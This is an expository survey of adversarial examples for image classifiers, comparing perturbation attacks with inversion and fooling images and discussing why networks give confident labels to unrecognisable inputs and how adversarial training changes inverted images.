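Perturbation attacks vary widely in running time. Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples via Invertible Neural Networks*, timed three standard attacks on one CIFAR-10 network. The sign method took 0.008 seconds per image, PGD took 0.32 seconds and the Carlini–Wagner attack took 44.7 seconds. The Carlini–Wagner attack made by far the smallest changes, with an average L2 distance of 0.085, compared with 1.5 for PGD. In their own tests, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps each, for a total of 200,000 steps per attack. They could usually have stopped much sooner, since 92% of searches were within 5% of the best result after 1,000 steps.

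| | Perturbation attack | Inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | a real image | noise, or a blank or average image |
| Real data | at least one image | none, unless the image prior is a model trained on real images |
| Gradients | usually; some attacks estimate them from queries or use another network | usually; evolutionary and single-pixel searches need only probabilities |
| Cost per image | from one gradient to 200,000 | from one gradient to tens of thousands of queries; one forward pass with a trained generator |
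| Diversity | as varied as the real images | depends on the starting points, the image prior and any diversity term |
| What people see | the original image, often with no visible change | usually static or abstract patterns |
| Transfer | 32% to 68% from four convolutional networks to transformers, counting any wrong label | 64% between ImageNet networks of one design and 17% to 21% between designs, counting only the same label |

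Whether an attack needs gradients doesn't distinguish the two kinds of attack. For example, SPSA, a perturbation attack in Papernot and colleagues' library, estimates the gradient by changing the input in random directions and comparing the outputs.

A successful perturbation attack gives an upper bound on the distance from an image to the nearest one that the network mislabels. Engineers can use these bounds to compare networks, as long as the attacks are strong enough. Inversion gives no comparable bound, but it can reveal confident predictions on inputs far from any test image. A network could resist every small change to its test images and still label static "lion" with near certainty.

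None of these papers runs inversion from noise and a perturbation attack on the same networks with the same definition of success. A fair test would use the same target classes, confidence threshold and number of gradients or queries for both attacks. People would also have to say what the images show.

### Changing the output and mapping it back

Some attacks start from a real image and also use an explicit inversion. An ordinary classifier has no unique inverse, so Bai and colleagues used an invertible network, which has as many outputs as inputs (3,072 for CIFAR-10). A few of the outputs are the logits, and the rest hold the information that the label doesn't depend on.

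The network consists mostly of blocks that compute y = x + g(x), where g brings any two inputs closer together. To undo a block, one can start with the guess x = y and repeatedly replace it with y − g(x). The guesses converge on a single answer because each round shrinks the error. Bai and colleagues also had to replace the final layers with invertible ones and fix one logit at zero, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The resulting network was 90% accurate.

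An inverse lets an attacker choose the classifier's output first and then compute an image that produces it. Bai and colleagues took a real image, averaged the probabilities of its two most likely classes, then set the second class slightly above the average and the first slightly below it, which guarantees that the label changes. But when they left the other outputs unchanged and mapped everything back to pixels, the image changed drastically.

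They therefore let the other outputs change too. One version fixes the altered logits and adjusts the rest so that z, the input to the final layers, stays as close as possible to its original value. Another adjusts all the outputs together. Both searches are fast because they involve only the final layers, and the rest of the network runs backwards only once, at the end.

| Attack | Accuracy after the attack | Average L2 change to the image | Average change to z | Seconds per image |
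|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7.71% | 1.52 | 23.93 | 0.3185 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 7.81% | 0.085 | 1.90 | 44.741 |
| Fixed logits, adjusting the rest | 0% | 9.57 | 0.059 | 0.0778 |
| Adjusting all outputs | 18.66% | 3.23 | 0.035 | 0.0489 |

Inversion attacks are four to six and a half times as fast as PGD, but they change the images much more. With fixed logits, the average L-infinity change is 0.88, so at least one colour value typically moves across most of its range. Bai and colleagues show some altered images that people can barely tell from the originals, but also an image of a frog that changed drastically.

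They had expected small changes to z to produce small changes to the image, but the fixed-logit attack changes z about 30 times less than the Carlini–Wagner attack does, and the image over 100 times more. The inverse can enlarge a change only up to a mathematical limit, but that limit evidently isn't low enough here. The likely reason is that the network strongly shrinks some directions, so the inverse stretches them. The pseudo-inverse caused the same problem when Pattichis and colleagues inverted networks layer by layer.

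The researchers also used the inverse to test what standard attacks change. They took the classifier's outputs for an attacked image, restored either the logits or the other outputs to their original values, and mapped the result back to an image. In both cases, the image no longer looked like a normal photograph. The attacks had changed both parts of the output together, even though only the logits determine the label.

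A *feature adversary* also uses an internal target, but doesn't require an invertible network. Sabour and colleagues introduced this attack, which Papernot and colleagues describe as a search for an image whose values at a chosen layer match those of a different image. In the common formula, L is the distance to the target values, and the budget limits the search to images close to the starting photograph. The attack therefore inverts a hidden layer under the same constraint as a perturbation attack.

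### Inverted images as a substitute for real data

Inversion can also supply the data for a perturbation attack. Finding a universal perturbation, one pattern that works on many photographs, normally requires a collection of real images. In *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018) instead used images made by inverting the classifier, which they call class impressions.

To make a class impression, they start from random pixels and raise the logit of a chosen class. They also slightly rotate, rescale, crop and recolour the image as they go, so that it has to keep its label under these changes. This acts as an image prior, and the impressions contain some natural-looking patterns. Each search stops at a random confidence between 55% and 99%, because real photographs also vary in how easy they are to recognise. They made ten impressions for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes,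 or 10,000 in total.

They then trained a generator to produce patterns that change no pixel by more than 10 of 255 brightness levels. If the classifier assigns an impression x to class c, the loss for a pattern v is

−ln(1 − p_c(x + v))

which falls as the pattern lowers the classifier's confidence in c. Another term rewards differences between patterns. Real photographs entered only when they tested the finished patterns on 50,000 ImageNet images.

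| Source of the pattern | Average share of labels changed, six networks |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 10.3% |
| Earlier method without data | 56.6% |
| Class impressions | 76.4% |
| Real photographs | 84.7% |

(The average for class impressions should be about 77%, because the summary uses a figure for VGG-19 that differs from the detailed results.)

The gap between impressions and photographs varied widely between networks. On VGG-F, a small convolutional network, the rate was 92.4% with impressions and 93.8% with photographs. On ResNet-152, it was 60.7% with impressions and 84.0% with photographs. The method that used photographs also computed its patterns differently, so the difference in data may not explain the whole gap. *NAG*, which trains a very similar generator on real photographs, would be a better comparison.

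The patterns also worked on networks that were not used to make them. Across the 30 pairs of different networks, patterns based on class impressions changed about 56% of labels on average, compared with about 52% for patterns based on photographs. When Mopuri and colleagues used three networks together to make the impressions and train the generator, the patterns changed 68.5% of labels on the other three.

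*Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021) later used a related kind of inverted image to make universal perturbations for classifiers of digits, clothing and small photographs. Mopuri and colleagues argue that an inverted image works for this purpose if the classifier labels it confidently, as it would a real image, even if it doesn't look like one. Their results largely support this, since a pattern that lowers the classifier's confidence in these images usually also changes its labels for real photographs.

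## Why unrecognisable inputs receive confident labels

The usual explanation of fooling images combines ideas that Nguyen and colleagues and Goodfellow and colleagues put forward in 2014. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A classifier divides the whole space of possible inputs among its classes.
2. The region it gives to a class is far larger than the region that real images of that class occupy.
3. In a nearly linear network, confidence grows with distance from the boundary between classes.
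4. A search can therefore easily find an input that lies deep inside a class's region but looks nothing like the class.

The first two claims hold for almost any image classifier. The claim about confidence depends on the type of network, and the limited range of pixel values complicates it.

### How much of the input space a class receives

A softmax classifier without a garbage class assigns every possible input to a class, because some class always has the largest probability. Even if every pixel is either black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images of 28 by 28 pixels, or about 10²³⁶. An MNIST classifier labels each of them as a digit, an average of about 10²³⁵ images per digit. Nobody knows how many of these a person would read as a 3, for example, but random pixels almost never form a digit. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions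 far away from the training data*, treat the share of digits among random images as zero or close to zero.

The appearance of the other images in a class's region depends on what information the network discards. Changes in the first layer's null space don't affect the output, however large they are. *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) calls changes that leave a layer's output the same "harmless", although they may alter the picture completely. A full-rank linear layer with at least as many outputs as inputs allows no such changes, but later steps also discard information, for example when a ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

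Jacobsen and colleagues studied this with an invertible ImageNet network whose outputs include 1,000 logits. Its error rate was 29.5%, between those of the standard networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The researchers combined the logits of one photograph with the remaining outputs of another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the logits of the first. To check that this wasn't peculiar to invertible networks, they used gradients to match logits on an ordinary ResNet-152 and got similar pictures.

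"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes classifiers' insensitivity to much of their input to the cross-entropy loss, which encourages a network to find enough evidence to pick the right label but not to use all of it. In one experiment, each MNIST training digit had an added pixel whose position indicated the class. A ResNet made no errors on the training digits, but it mislabelled 73.8% of test digits when the extra pixel was removed and the digits themselves were left intact. In a second experiment, the test digits were also intact, but the background textures, which had matched the digit classes during training, were random. The error rate was 87.8%.

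Jacobsen and colleagues then added a loss term that penalises class information in the outputs that don't affect the label. With the same invertible architecture, this lowered the error rate from 57.1% to 34.7% when the extra pixel was missing, and from 73.7% to 60.0% with random textures. (The paper's headline improvement of about 38 points is larger because the baseline is an ordinary ResNet.) The loss function therefore seems to be part of the cause, but many errors remain.

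The patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved suggest that networks also classify objects without regard to how their parts fit together. When the researchers removed some of the repeated elements, the network's confidence often fell slightly, which means the extra copies had been raising it in those cases. A network that had learned the overall structure of a fox or a remote control should become less confident when an image contains extra pairs of ears or too many buttons.

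### Model metamers

In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to a person. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made equivalent inputs for neural networks. They recorded the values that a natural image produces at one stage of a network, then started from white noise and used gradient descent to find an input that produces nearly the same values. This inverts a hidden layer without requiring the input to stay close to any real image.

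They kept a metamer only if it matched its target much better than random pairs of images match each other and the network put it in the same class as the original. People then sorted natural images and metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The first experiment had 22 participants and five standard ImageNet networks, and the second had 21 participants and five networks trained on larger datasets.

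For all ten networks, people recognised fewer metamers when the match was at a later stage. Recognition was close to chance at the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise, but the networks still classified them as accurately as natural images. Since matching one stage also matches every later stage, the network should label a close match with about the same confidence as the original photograph. Metamers that look like noise are fooling images, and each lies in nearly the same preimage as a photograph that the network labels correctly.

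Four networks trained without labels gave similar results, so cross-entropy on class labels can't be the only cause of this kind of invariance. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, didn't make the metamers easier to recognise. Adding a smoothness penalty to the search did, but they were still much harder to recognise than natural images. Metamers from the late stages of two speech-recognition networks also sounded like noise, and people rarely identified the words.

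Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across the networks tested, people more often recognised the metamers that other networks also recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences between inputs that other networks and people respond to. A gradient search leaves some of its starting noise in place, and a second network may respond to that noise, which is consistent with their conclusion.

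The experiment doesn't measure what share of a preimage is unrecognisable, because the search may not sample the preimage evenly. People also score higher when they are forced to choose among 16 categories than they would if they had to name the object themselves.

### Robustness and invariance

Tramèr and colleagues show why training a network to ignore small, meaningless changes may make it less sensitive to meaningful ones. Suppose the nearest image that people would put in a different class is at a distance ε* from a photograph. A network that keeps the photograph's label for every change up to a distance larger than ε* must get that image wrong. If the network is robust only up to a smaller distance, it may still mislabel images further away in which people see the original object.

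A budget could avoid both errors if the distance measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. But anyone with such a measure could classify every image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Tramèr and colleagues use this argument to prove that building the measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

They tested this on MNIST digits altered by up to 0.4 per pixel, using only those in which people now saw a different digit. An undefended network agreed with people on 51% of them, while five defended networks agreed on between 8% and 27%. Three of the five were not designed to withstand changes of this type and size, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But among networks trained against L-infinity perturbations, those trained against larger ones also agreed with people less often. Jacobsen (2019) had already reported in *Exploiting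 Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained for this kind of robustness are more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones.

Excessive invariance needn't lower accuracy on ordinary test images. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps to predict whether a digit is an 8, and changes of 0.4 per pixel don't destroy that clue. But the number of bright pixels has little to do with what makes something an 8, and people can alter the shape while leaving the clue in place. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits during training, robust networks agreed with people more often, but networks trained against large perturbations still agreed with them less often than an undefended one did.

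Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise. This does not contradict the results of Tramèr and colleagues, who tested whether a label survives a limited change, because Feather and colleagues looked for inputs with the same hidden values at any distance. The two properties are only loosely related. Across 26 vision models, robustness to perturbations correlated at 0.73 with how well people recognised the metamers, mostly because adversarially trained models did better on both. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

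### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute both perturbed images and fooling images to networks that are too linear. Take a linear score w·x with n inputs, and let m be the average size of the weights. A sign step of size ε changes the score by

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

No input changes by more than ε, but the total effect grows with the number of inputs. A colour ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If m is 0.01 and every value changes by one brightness level out of 255, the score changes by 5.9, which is enough to raise a two-class classifier's confidence from 5% to 95%.

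If the same changes had random signs, most of their effects would cancel out. With weights of equal size, the typical effect would be εm√n, or about 0.015. This is why a change that follows the gradient does much more damage than random noise of the same size.

The same arithmetic applies to fooling images. If a black picture has a score of zero and half the weights are positive, raising only the values with positive weights by 1.6 brightness levels adds 4.7 to the score. The classifier is then 99% confident, although a person would still see a black picture.

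(The effect is proportional to n only if the average weight stays the same. Engineers often start training with weights that shrink roughly as 1/√n, in which case the effect grows with √n.)

This arithmetic is exact for linear classifiers. A logistic regression trained to distinguish 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered by the sign method with ε = 0.25. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that engineers choose ReLUs and similar units because nearly linear networks are easier to train. In their experiment, moving a picture of a 4 along the sign direction changed a maxout network's logits in visibly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε.

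If networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights, that would also explain why perturbations transfer between them. When a maxout network and a softmax regression both mislabelled an altered digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Averaging twelve maxout networks helped little, since attacks aimed at the whole group still caused an error rate of 91.1%. Quirks of individual networks therefore can't be the main reason perturbation attacks succeed.

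### Feeding noise to different classifiers

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether linearity also explains why classifiers give confident labels to unrecognisable inputs. They fed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise to several MNIST classifiers and, as in their CIFAR-10 test, counted any probability above 0.5 as an error.

| Classifier | Error rate on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
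| Maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with ten independent sigmoids | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression (no hidden layers) | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial-basis network | 0% | no errors |

With independent sigmoids, the network could give all ten digits a low probability, but it still labelled most of the noise confidently. The softmax's requirement that probabilities sum to one therefore explains only part of the problem.

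A radial-basis network gives a class high probability only near a stored centre, so it doesn't become more confident as inputs get further from the data. Perturbing inputs by the sign method with ε = 0.25 still caused an error rate of 55.4%, but the network's average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%. However, radial-basis units respond to only a small part of the input space and generalise poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper versions, but any model resistant enough to perturbations had a high error rate even on its training set.

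Softmax regression is completely linear before the softmax, yet it made fewer errors than the maxout network, so linearity alone can't explain the differences. How steeply the logits rise presumably matters too, since steeper logits reach high confidence sooner.

The noise samples also weren't valid images. Each value came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two-thirds of the values fell outside the pixel range of 0 to 1. A typical sample is 28 units from zero in the L2 norm, as far as an all-white image. Linear models tend to give extreme scores to inputs that far from zero, so the test may overstate how confidently these networks label noise with valid pixel values.

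### Confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues turned the claim about distance into a theorem. Take a ReLU network and almost any input x, and multiply x by a growing number α. The confidence in some class then approaches 100%. The proof has four steps:

1. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as every unit stays in the same state, the whole network computes a linear formula, Vx + a.
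2. The inputs that share one pattern of states form a convex region with flat sides. The number of regions is finite.
3. A straight line can't return to a convex region after leaving it. The line from zero through x therefore crosses a finite number of boundaries and then stays in one region forever.
4. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V. The class with the largest vₖ·x pulls ahead of the others in proportion to α, and the softmax turns this growing lead into near certainty.

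The theorem requires that no two rows of V are identical, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. "Almost any" is needed because two classes can tie. In the three-input classifier with the score x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃, the input (2, 1, 0) has a score of zero at every scale, so its confidence stays at 50%. The input (0.1, 0, 0) starts with a confidence of 52% and reaches 99% when multiplied by 46.

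Dividing all the logits by a constant is a common way to make a classifier less confident, but it doesn't prevent this, because a larger α compensates for it. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial-basis networks, by contrast, lose confidence far from every training point, because all their logits shrink towards zero and the softmax spreads the probability evenly over the classes.

*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) found a similar contrast in two-class problems. On data unlike the training set, fully connected ReLU networks gave extreme probabilities regardless of how many points they were trained on, while two kinds of nonparametric Bayesian model gave probabilities around 0.5.

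The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, but only those with ReLU-type activations. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that people often overstate the theorem's scope. It doesn't cover a vision transformer such as ViT-B/16, because the attention layers aren't piecewise linear. But the single-pixel search by Gupta and colleagues also produced near-certain labels on ViT-B/16, so networks outside the theorem can still give unrecognisable inputs confident labels.

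### Images can't be arbitrarily bright

A more serious objection is that the theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, while pixels have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues acknowledged this and tested how much it matters. They multiplied random images by the smallest α that produced 99.9% confidence, then clipped the pixels to the range from 0 to 1. In a separate test, they started with smoothed noise within the pixel range and used PGD to raise the network's confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. The networks below had ordinary training. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

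| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median α needed for 99.9% confidence | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Share still above 95% confidence after clipping | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Average confidence on smoothed noise | 46.3% | 72.0% | 82.5% | 61.4% |
| Average confidence after PGD | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

At the median α for CIFAR-10, clipping sets about 88% of the colour values to full brightness, which changes the image from ordinary static to nearly white with scattered darker specks. For SVHN the figure is about 96%. People still wouldn't see a house number in such an image, but its high score shows that the network is confident about nearly blank images, which differs from being confident about inputs far outside the pixel range.

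The results on smoothed noise are more relevant to inversion. Without a search, the MNIST network's average confidence was 46.3%, much lower than the 98.35% error rate on Gaussian noise would suggest. The networks and the noise both differed, so the pixel range may not explain the whole gap. After the search, average confidence was nearly 100% on all four datasets, and the examples that Hein and colleagues show still don't resemble digits or objects. So unrecognisable inputs that receive confident labels exist close to ordinary noise, but finding them reliably takes a search.

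### Would it help to model the images themselves?

Given the size of each class's region, Nguyen and colleagues proposed remedying the problem with a generative model of images and labels together. Unlike an ordinary classifier, such a model would estimate p(X), the probability of the image itself, so a system could distrust a confident label when p(X) is low. They couldn't test this on ImageNet because the generative models of 2014 didn't scale to such large images.

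On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a kind of deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model that could also classify digits. Its error rate was 0.88% on ordinary digits but 97.5% on digits altered by the sign method with ε = 0.25. They concluded that being generative isn't enough to make a model resistant to adversarial examples.

That is a fair conclusion about perturbations, but it doesn't refute the proposal. The test used slightly altered digits, not fooling images, and measured the model's labels without using p(X) to reject any inputs. A model may assign a fairly high probability to an altered digit but not to static. A bigger worry for defences based on generative models is that their estimates of p(X) may be unreliable. Hein and colleagues cite reports of such models giving high probability to images unlike their training data.

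### Which explanation covers which attack

Only one of these explanations, that many small effects add up, clearly covers both perturbation attacks and fooling images. A perturbation attack combines enough small effects to cross a nearby boundary, and inversion continues in the same direction until confidence is high. The explanation is better established for perturbations, because the sign method follows directly from it and works on very different networks. For fooling images, it predicts high confidence but doesn't explain why people can't recognise them.

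The size of each class's region and the theorem of Hein and colleagues are relevant only to inputs far from the data. They help explain how fooling images are possible, but not why a boundary lies so close to a photograph that an invisible change can move the photograph across it.

Excessive invariance explains invariance-based examples and also what fooling images look like, since an overly invariant network can give static and a photograph the same logits. It doesn't directly explain perturbation attacks, which have to change something the network responds to. But a network that relies on too few clues can be both too invariant and too sensitive to small changes. The network that learned to read digits from a single extra pixel ignored the shape of the digit, and removing that pixel was often enough to make it fail. The same idea extends to ordinary photographs through non-robust features,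 which predict the label but can be reversed by a small change.

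## What adversarial training does to inverted images

Researchers developed adversarial training to make classifiers resist perturbation attacks, but it also changes the images that inversion produces. Inverting an ordinary classifier tends to produce something like static, while inverting an adversarially trained one often produces an animal or object that a person can recognise. The leading explanation is that adversarial training discourages the network from relying on non-robust features.

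### Training against the worst nearby image

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst image near each of them:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here E is the average over training images x with labels y. The inner maximisation is a perturbation attack, usually PGD, on the current network. The outer minimisation is an ordinary weight update on the attacked images, which keep their original labels. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet this way, with seven attack steps per update and an L2 budget of 3. Each update therefore takes about eight forward and backward passes instead of one. The L2 budget, spread evenly over the image, allows a change of about two brightness levels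 per colour value.

To see which patterns adversarial training penalises, suppose an image has one informative pixel and 1,000 faint ones, all with random noise of standard deviation 0.1. Measured from mid-grey, the informative pixel averages 0.2 for one class and −0.2 for the other, while each faint pixel averages 0.01 and −0.01.

Ordinary training favours the faint pattern because a classifier that adds up the faint pixels is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 97.7% for one that uses only the informative pixel. The sum is this reliable because it averages 10 or −10 and its noise is only about 3.2.

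An attacker who can change every pixel by up to 0.02 can move the sum of the faint pixels from 10 to −10, so the second classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack only lowers the informative pixel from 0.2 to 0.18, so the first classifier is still right 96.4% of the time. Adversarial training penalises errors on attacked images, so the network learns to rely more on the informative pixel.

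### Predictive features that people overlook

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary photographs are full of patterns like the faint one. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its product with the label is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A non-robust feature, such as the sum of the faint pixels, is useful but not robustly useful.

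On this account, a network uses non-robust features because they improve its accuracy, and perturbation attacks work by reversing those features. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a new label for it, and perturbed it slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label. They then trained a new network on the perturbed images with the new labels. To a person, nearly all of these images looked mislabelled, but the new network still did well on ordinary test images when scored against their correct labels.

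| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, one fixed new label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broader ones, such as dogs and crabs.)

The last row is the hardest test. If every dog has the new label "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will classify real dogs as cats. The network can do better than chance on the test images only by learning something the perturbations added. Its accuracy is 43.7%, well above the 10% expected from guessing.

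In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used inversion to remove non-robust features. They started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until a robust network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same values for it as for a given training image. They did this for the whole training set, then trained a new network on the resulting images in the ordinary way, without adversarial attacks. The new network was fairly resistant to perturbations. When they used an ordinary network to make the images instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

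Non-robust features would also explain why attacks transfer, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images, and attacks made on the original network transferred more often to the architectures that classified real test images more accurately.

### Objections to this account

Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others. A new network trained on images with these perturbations can't learn to classify real images, so some adversarial examples don't exploit useful features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. They claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples, and that cause is enough to keep ordinary networks vulnerable.

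Goh pointed out that a perturbation towards "cat" may also add faint robust features of a cat. He found that training on these features alone gives a small amount of test accuracy when the new labels are random. They are a less convincing explanation of the 43.7%, because the robust features in that training set are mostly associated with the wrong class.

The claim that people can't see these features also needs qualifying, because people may perceive some of them without normally using them to name an object. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given to adversarial images. For most of the images, they chose correctly at rates well above chance.

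### Inverting a robust classifier

If adversarial training stops a network from using faint patterns, a search that raises the score for "dog" should have to add something visibly dog-like. Santurkar and colleagues tested this with a gradient search without a smoothness penalty, blurring or a generator.

They first fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the real images of each class and drew a random starting image from it. These starting images are blurry patches with roughly the colours and layout of the class. For ImageNet, they then took 60 steps of size 1 to lower the loss for the chosen label. The image could move up to 40 units from the start, about 13 times the limit used in training.

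The random samples shown are varied and mostly recognisable. The Inception Score, a measure of image quality, is high when a standard classifier labels the images confidently and the labels vary. On ImageNet the inverted images scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 331.9 for real photographs. On CIFAR-10 they scored 7.5, below BigGAN's 9.22.

The ImageNet score is less impressive than it looks. Santurkar and colleagues note that their samples are essentially adversarial examples, which can transfer to the classifier that computes the score and make it overconfident. Their samples did much worse than BigGAN's on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (36.0 compared with 7.4, where lower is better). The starting images also contain information about the class, which static wouldn't.

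Robustness also doesn't guarantee that the network has learned the right visible features. When Santurkar and colleagues tried to turn zebras into horses using one robust classifier, the resulting images didn't show plausible horses, apparently because the network associated horses with blue sky.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, inverted the last hidden layer instead of the label. They started from one photograph and searched for an image that produced the same values in that layer as a second photograph. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the result usually still looked like the first photograph. With a robust ResNet-50, it looked like the second, even when the search started from noise or the second photograph came from a class the network had never seen.

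They then limited how far the search could move from the first photograph. A small change could bring the ordinary network's hidden values close to the target. The robust network's values couldn't get close until the limit was much larger than its training budget, so it also resists changes somewhat larger than those it was trained on. These comparisons rest on displayed images and distances, but Feather and colleagues found a consistent result in their metamer experiments, where people recognised more of the metamers from adversarially trained networks.

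### Better gradients or more information?

Ilyas and colleagues give a simple model in which adversarial training improves the input gradient. Two classes have normal distributions with opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier has the gradient Σ⁻¹μ, which gives more weight to directions with little noise. For L2 budgets that aren't too large, adversarial training learns the same means but replaces Σ with

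Σ/2 + I/λ + (Σ/λ + Σ²/4)^½

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a number that depends on the budget.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with μ = (1, 0.1) and variances of 1 and 0.01. The ordinary gradient is (1, 10), so a gradient step changes the second pixel ten times as much as the first, although the classes differ mainly in the first. With λ = 1, the formula gives variances of about 2.62 and 1.11, and the gradient becomes (0.38, 0.09). A step now changes the second pixel about a quarter as much as the first, which is much closer to the direction from one class's average to the other's. An inversion search would therefore make the input look more like a typical member of the target class.

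This model concerns gradients, but a robust network might also retain more information about what the image shows. *MAGIC* (2022) describes a similar disagreement in the literature. One view is that adversarial training teaches the classifier more high-level features, and another is that it keeps the gradients closer to the set of natural images. (*MAGIC* itself makes images with a classifier trained on a small perturbation budget, which keeps its accuracy high.)

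In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) distinguished between the two possibilities by reconstructing images without the classifier's input gradients. They passed ImageNet photographs through a frozen classifier and trained a GAN to rebuild each photograph from its 1,000 logits. The discriminator checked whether the result looked natural and whether it matched the logits.

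Even an ordinary ResNet-152's logits contained enough information to recover a photograph's colours, textures and background, though the reconstructions lost details such as whether a dog faced left or right and the number of hockey players. Reconstructions from a robust ResNet-152 were better. Four people compared 64 pairs of reconstructions with the original photographs and chose the robust network's version 76.5% of the time. The robust network's reconstructions also differed less from the originals on LPIPS, an automatic measure of perceptual difference (0.314 compared with 0.376).

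Robust logits therefore seem to contain more visible detail, so better gradients are probably not the whole explanation. But the ordinary network also kept some of what makes a photograph recognisable. When inverting the same kind of network produces static, part of the problem is how the search selects among the many images that fit. The GAN selects better partly because it was trained on real photographs, so its reconstructions also depend on a strong image prior.

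### Recognisable images without robust training

If the choice of image is part of the problem, a better search might get recognisable images from an ordinary network. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, did this with CLIP, without adversarial training or an image generator. Freiberger and colleagues had made fooling images for the same kind of model.

Their method writes the image as a sum of components at many resolutions, from a single colour for the whole picture up to 224 by 224 pixels:

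image = ½ + ½ tanh(sum of all components, each enlarged to full size)

The tanh function keeps the pixels in range, as in the Carlini–Wagner attack. The search adjusts all the components at once to raise the cosine similarity between the image and a caption. It takes 100 steps, and each step averages the gradients from 32 randomly shifted, noisy copies of the image. Fort and Whitaker also averaged over three CLIP models, though one model was enough.

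Splitting the image into coarse and fine components changes how fast different patterns grow. It doesn't rule out static, because the finest component can represent any image on its own. The gradient for the single-colour component is the sum of the gradients of all 50,176 pixels. If most of them point slightly towards brighter, the sum is large and the whole picture brightens quickly. If they alternate between brighter and darker, as in fine static, they cancel out and only the fine components change. The search therefore tends to find images with large, smooth shapes first.

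In a comparison that added the parts one by one, changing pixels directly gave the familiar noise-like patterns. Averaging over models and altered copies gave the picture some structure, and the multi-resolution version gave a coherent image. Fort and Whitaker say that neither the altered copies nor the multi-resolution search is enough alone. The finished pictures have about the same balance of coarse and fine detail as natural photographs. Because CLIP gives a high score to an image that spells out its caption, Fort and Whitaker penalised similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to keep words out of the pictures. Some CLIP models also gave poor images for no obvious reason.

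CLIP has no fixed list of classes, but classifiers that have one provide similar evidence. Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, inverted CIFAR-10 classifiers with a method based on Google's DeepDream, which optimises a coarse version of the image before finer ones. The method greatly improved the images from two ordinary networks but made little difference to those from a robust one.

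Adversarial training is not necessary for recognisable inversions, because a network trained without it can give either static or a picture of a volcano, depending on the image prior. The prior matters less with a robust network, whose gradients already favour larger, more visible changes. An unrecognisable inversion is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned nothing recognisable about the class, though it does show that the network classifies static as an example of that class.

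*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that a diffusion model produces better images when a robust classifier guides it than when an ordinary one does.

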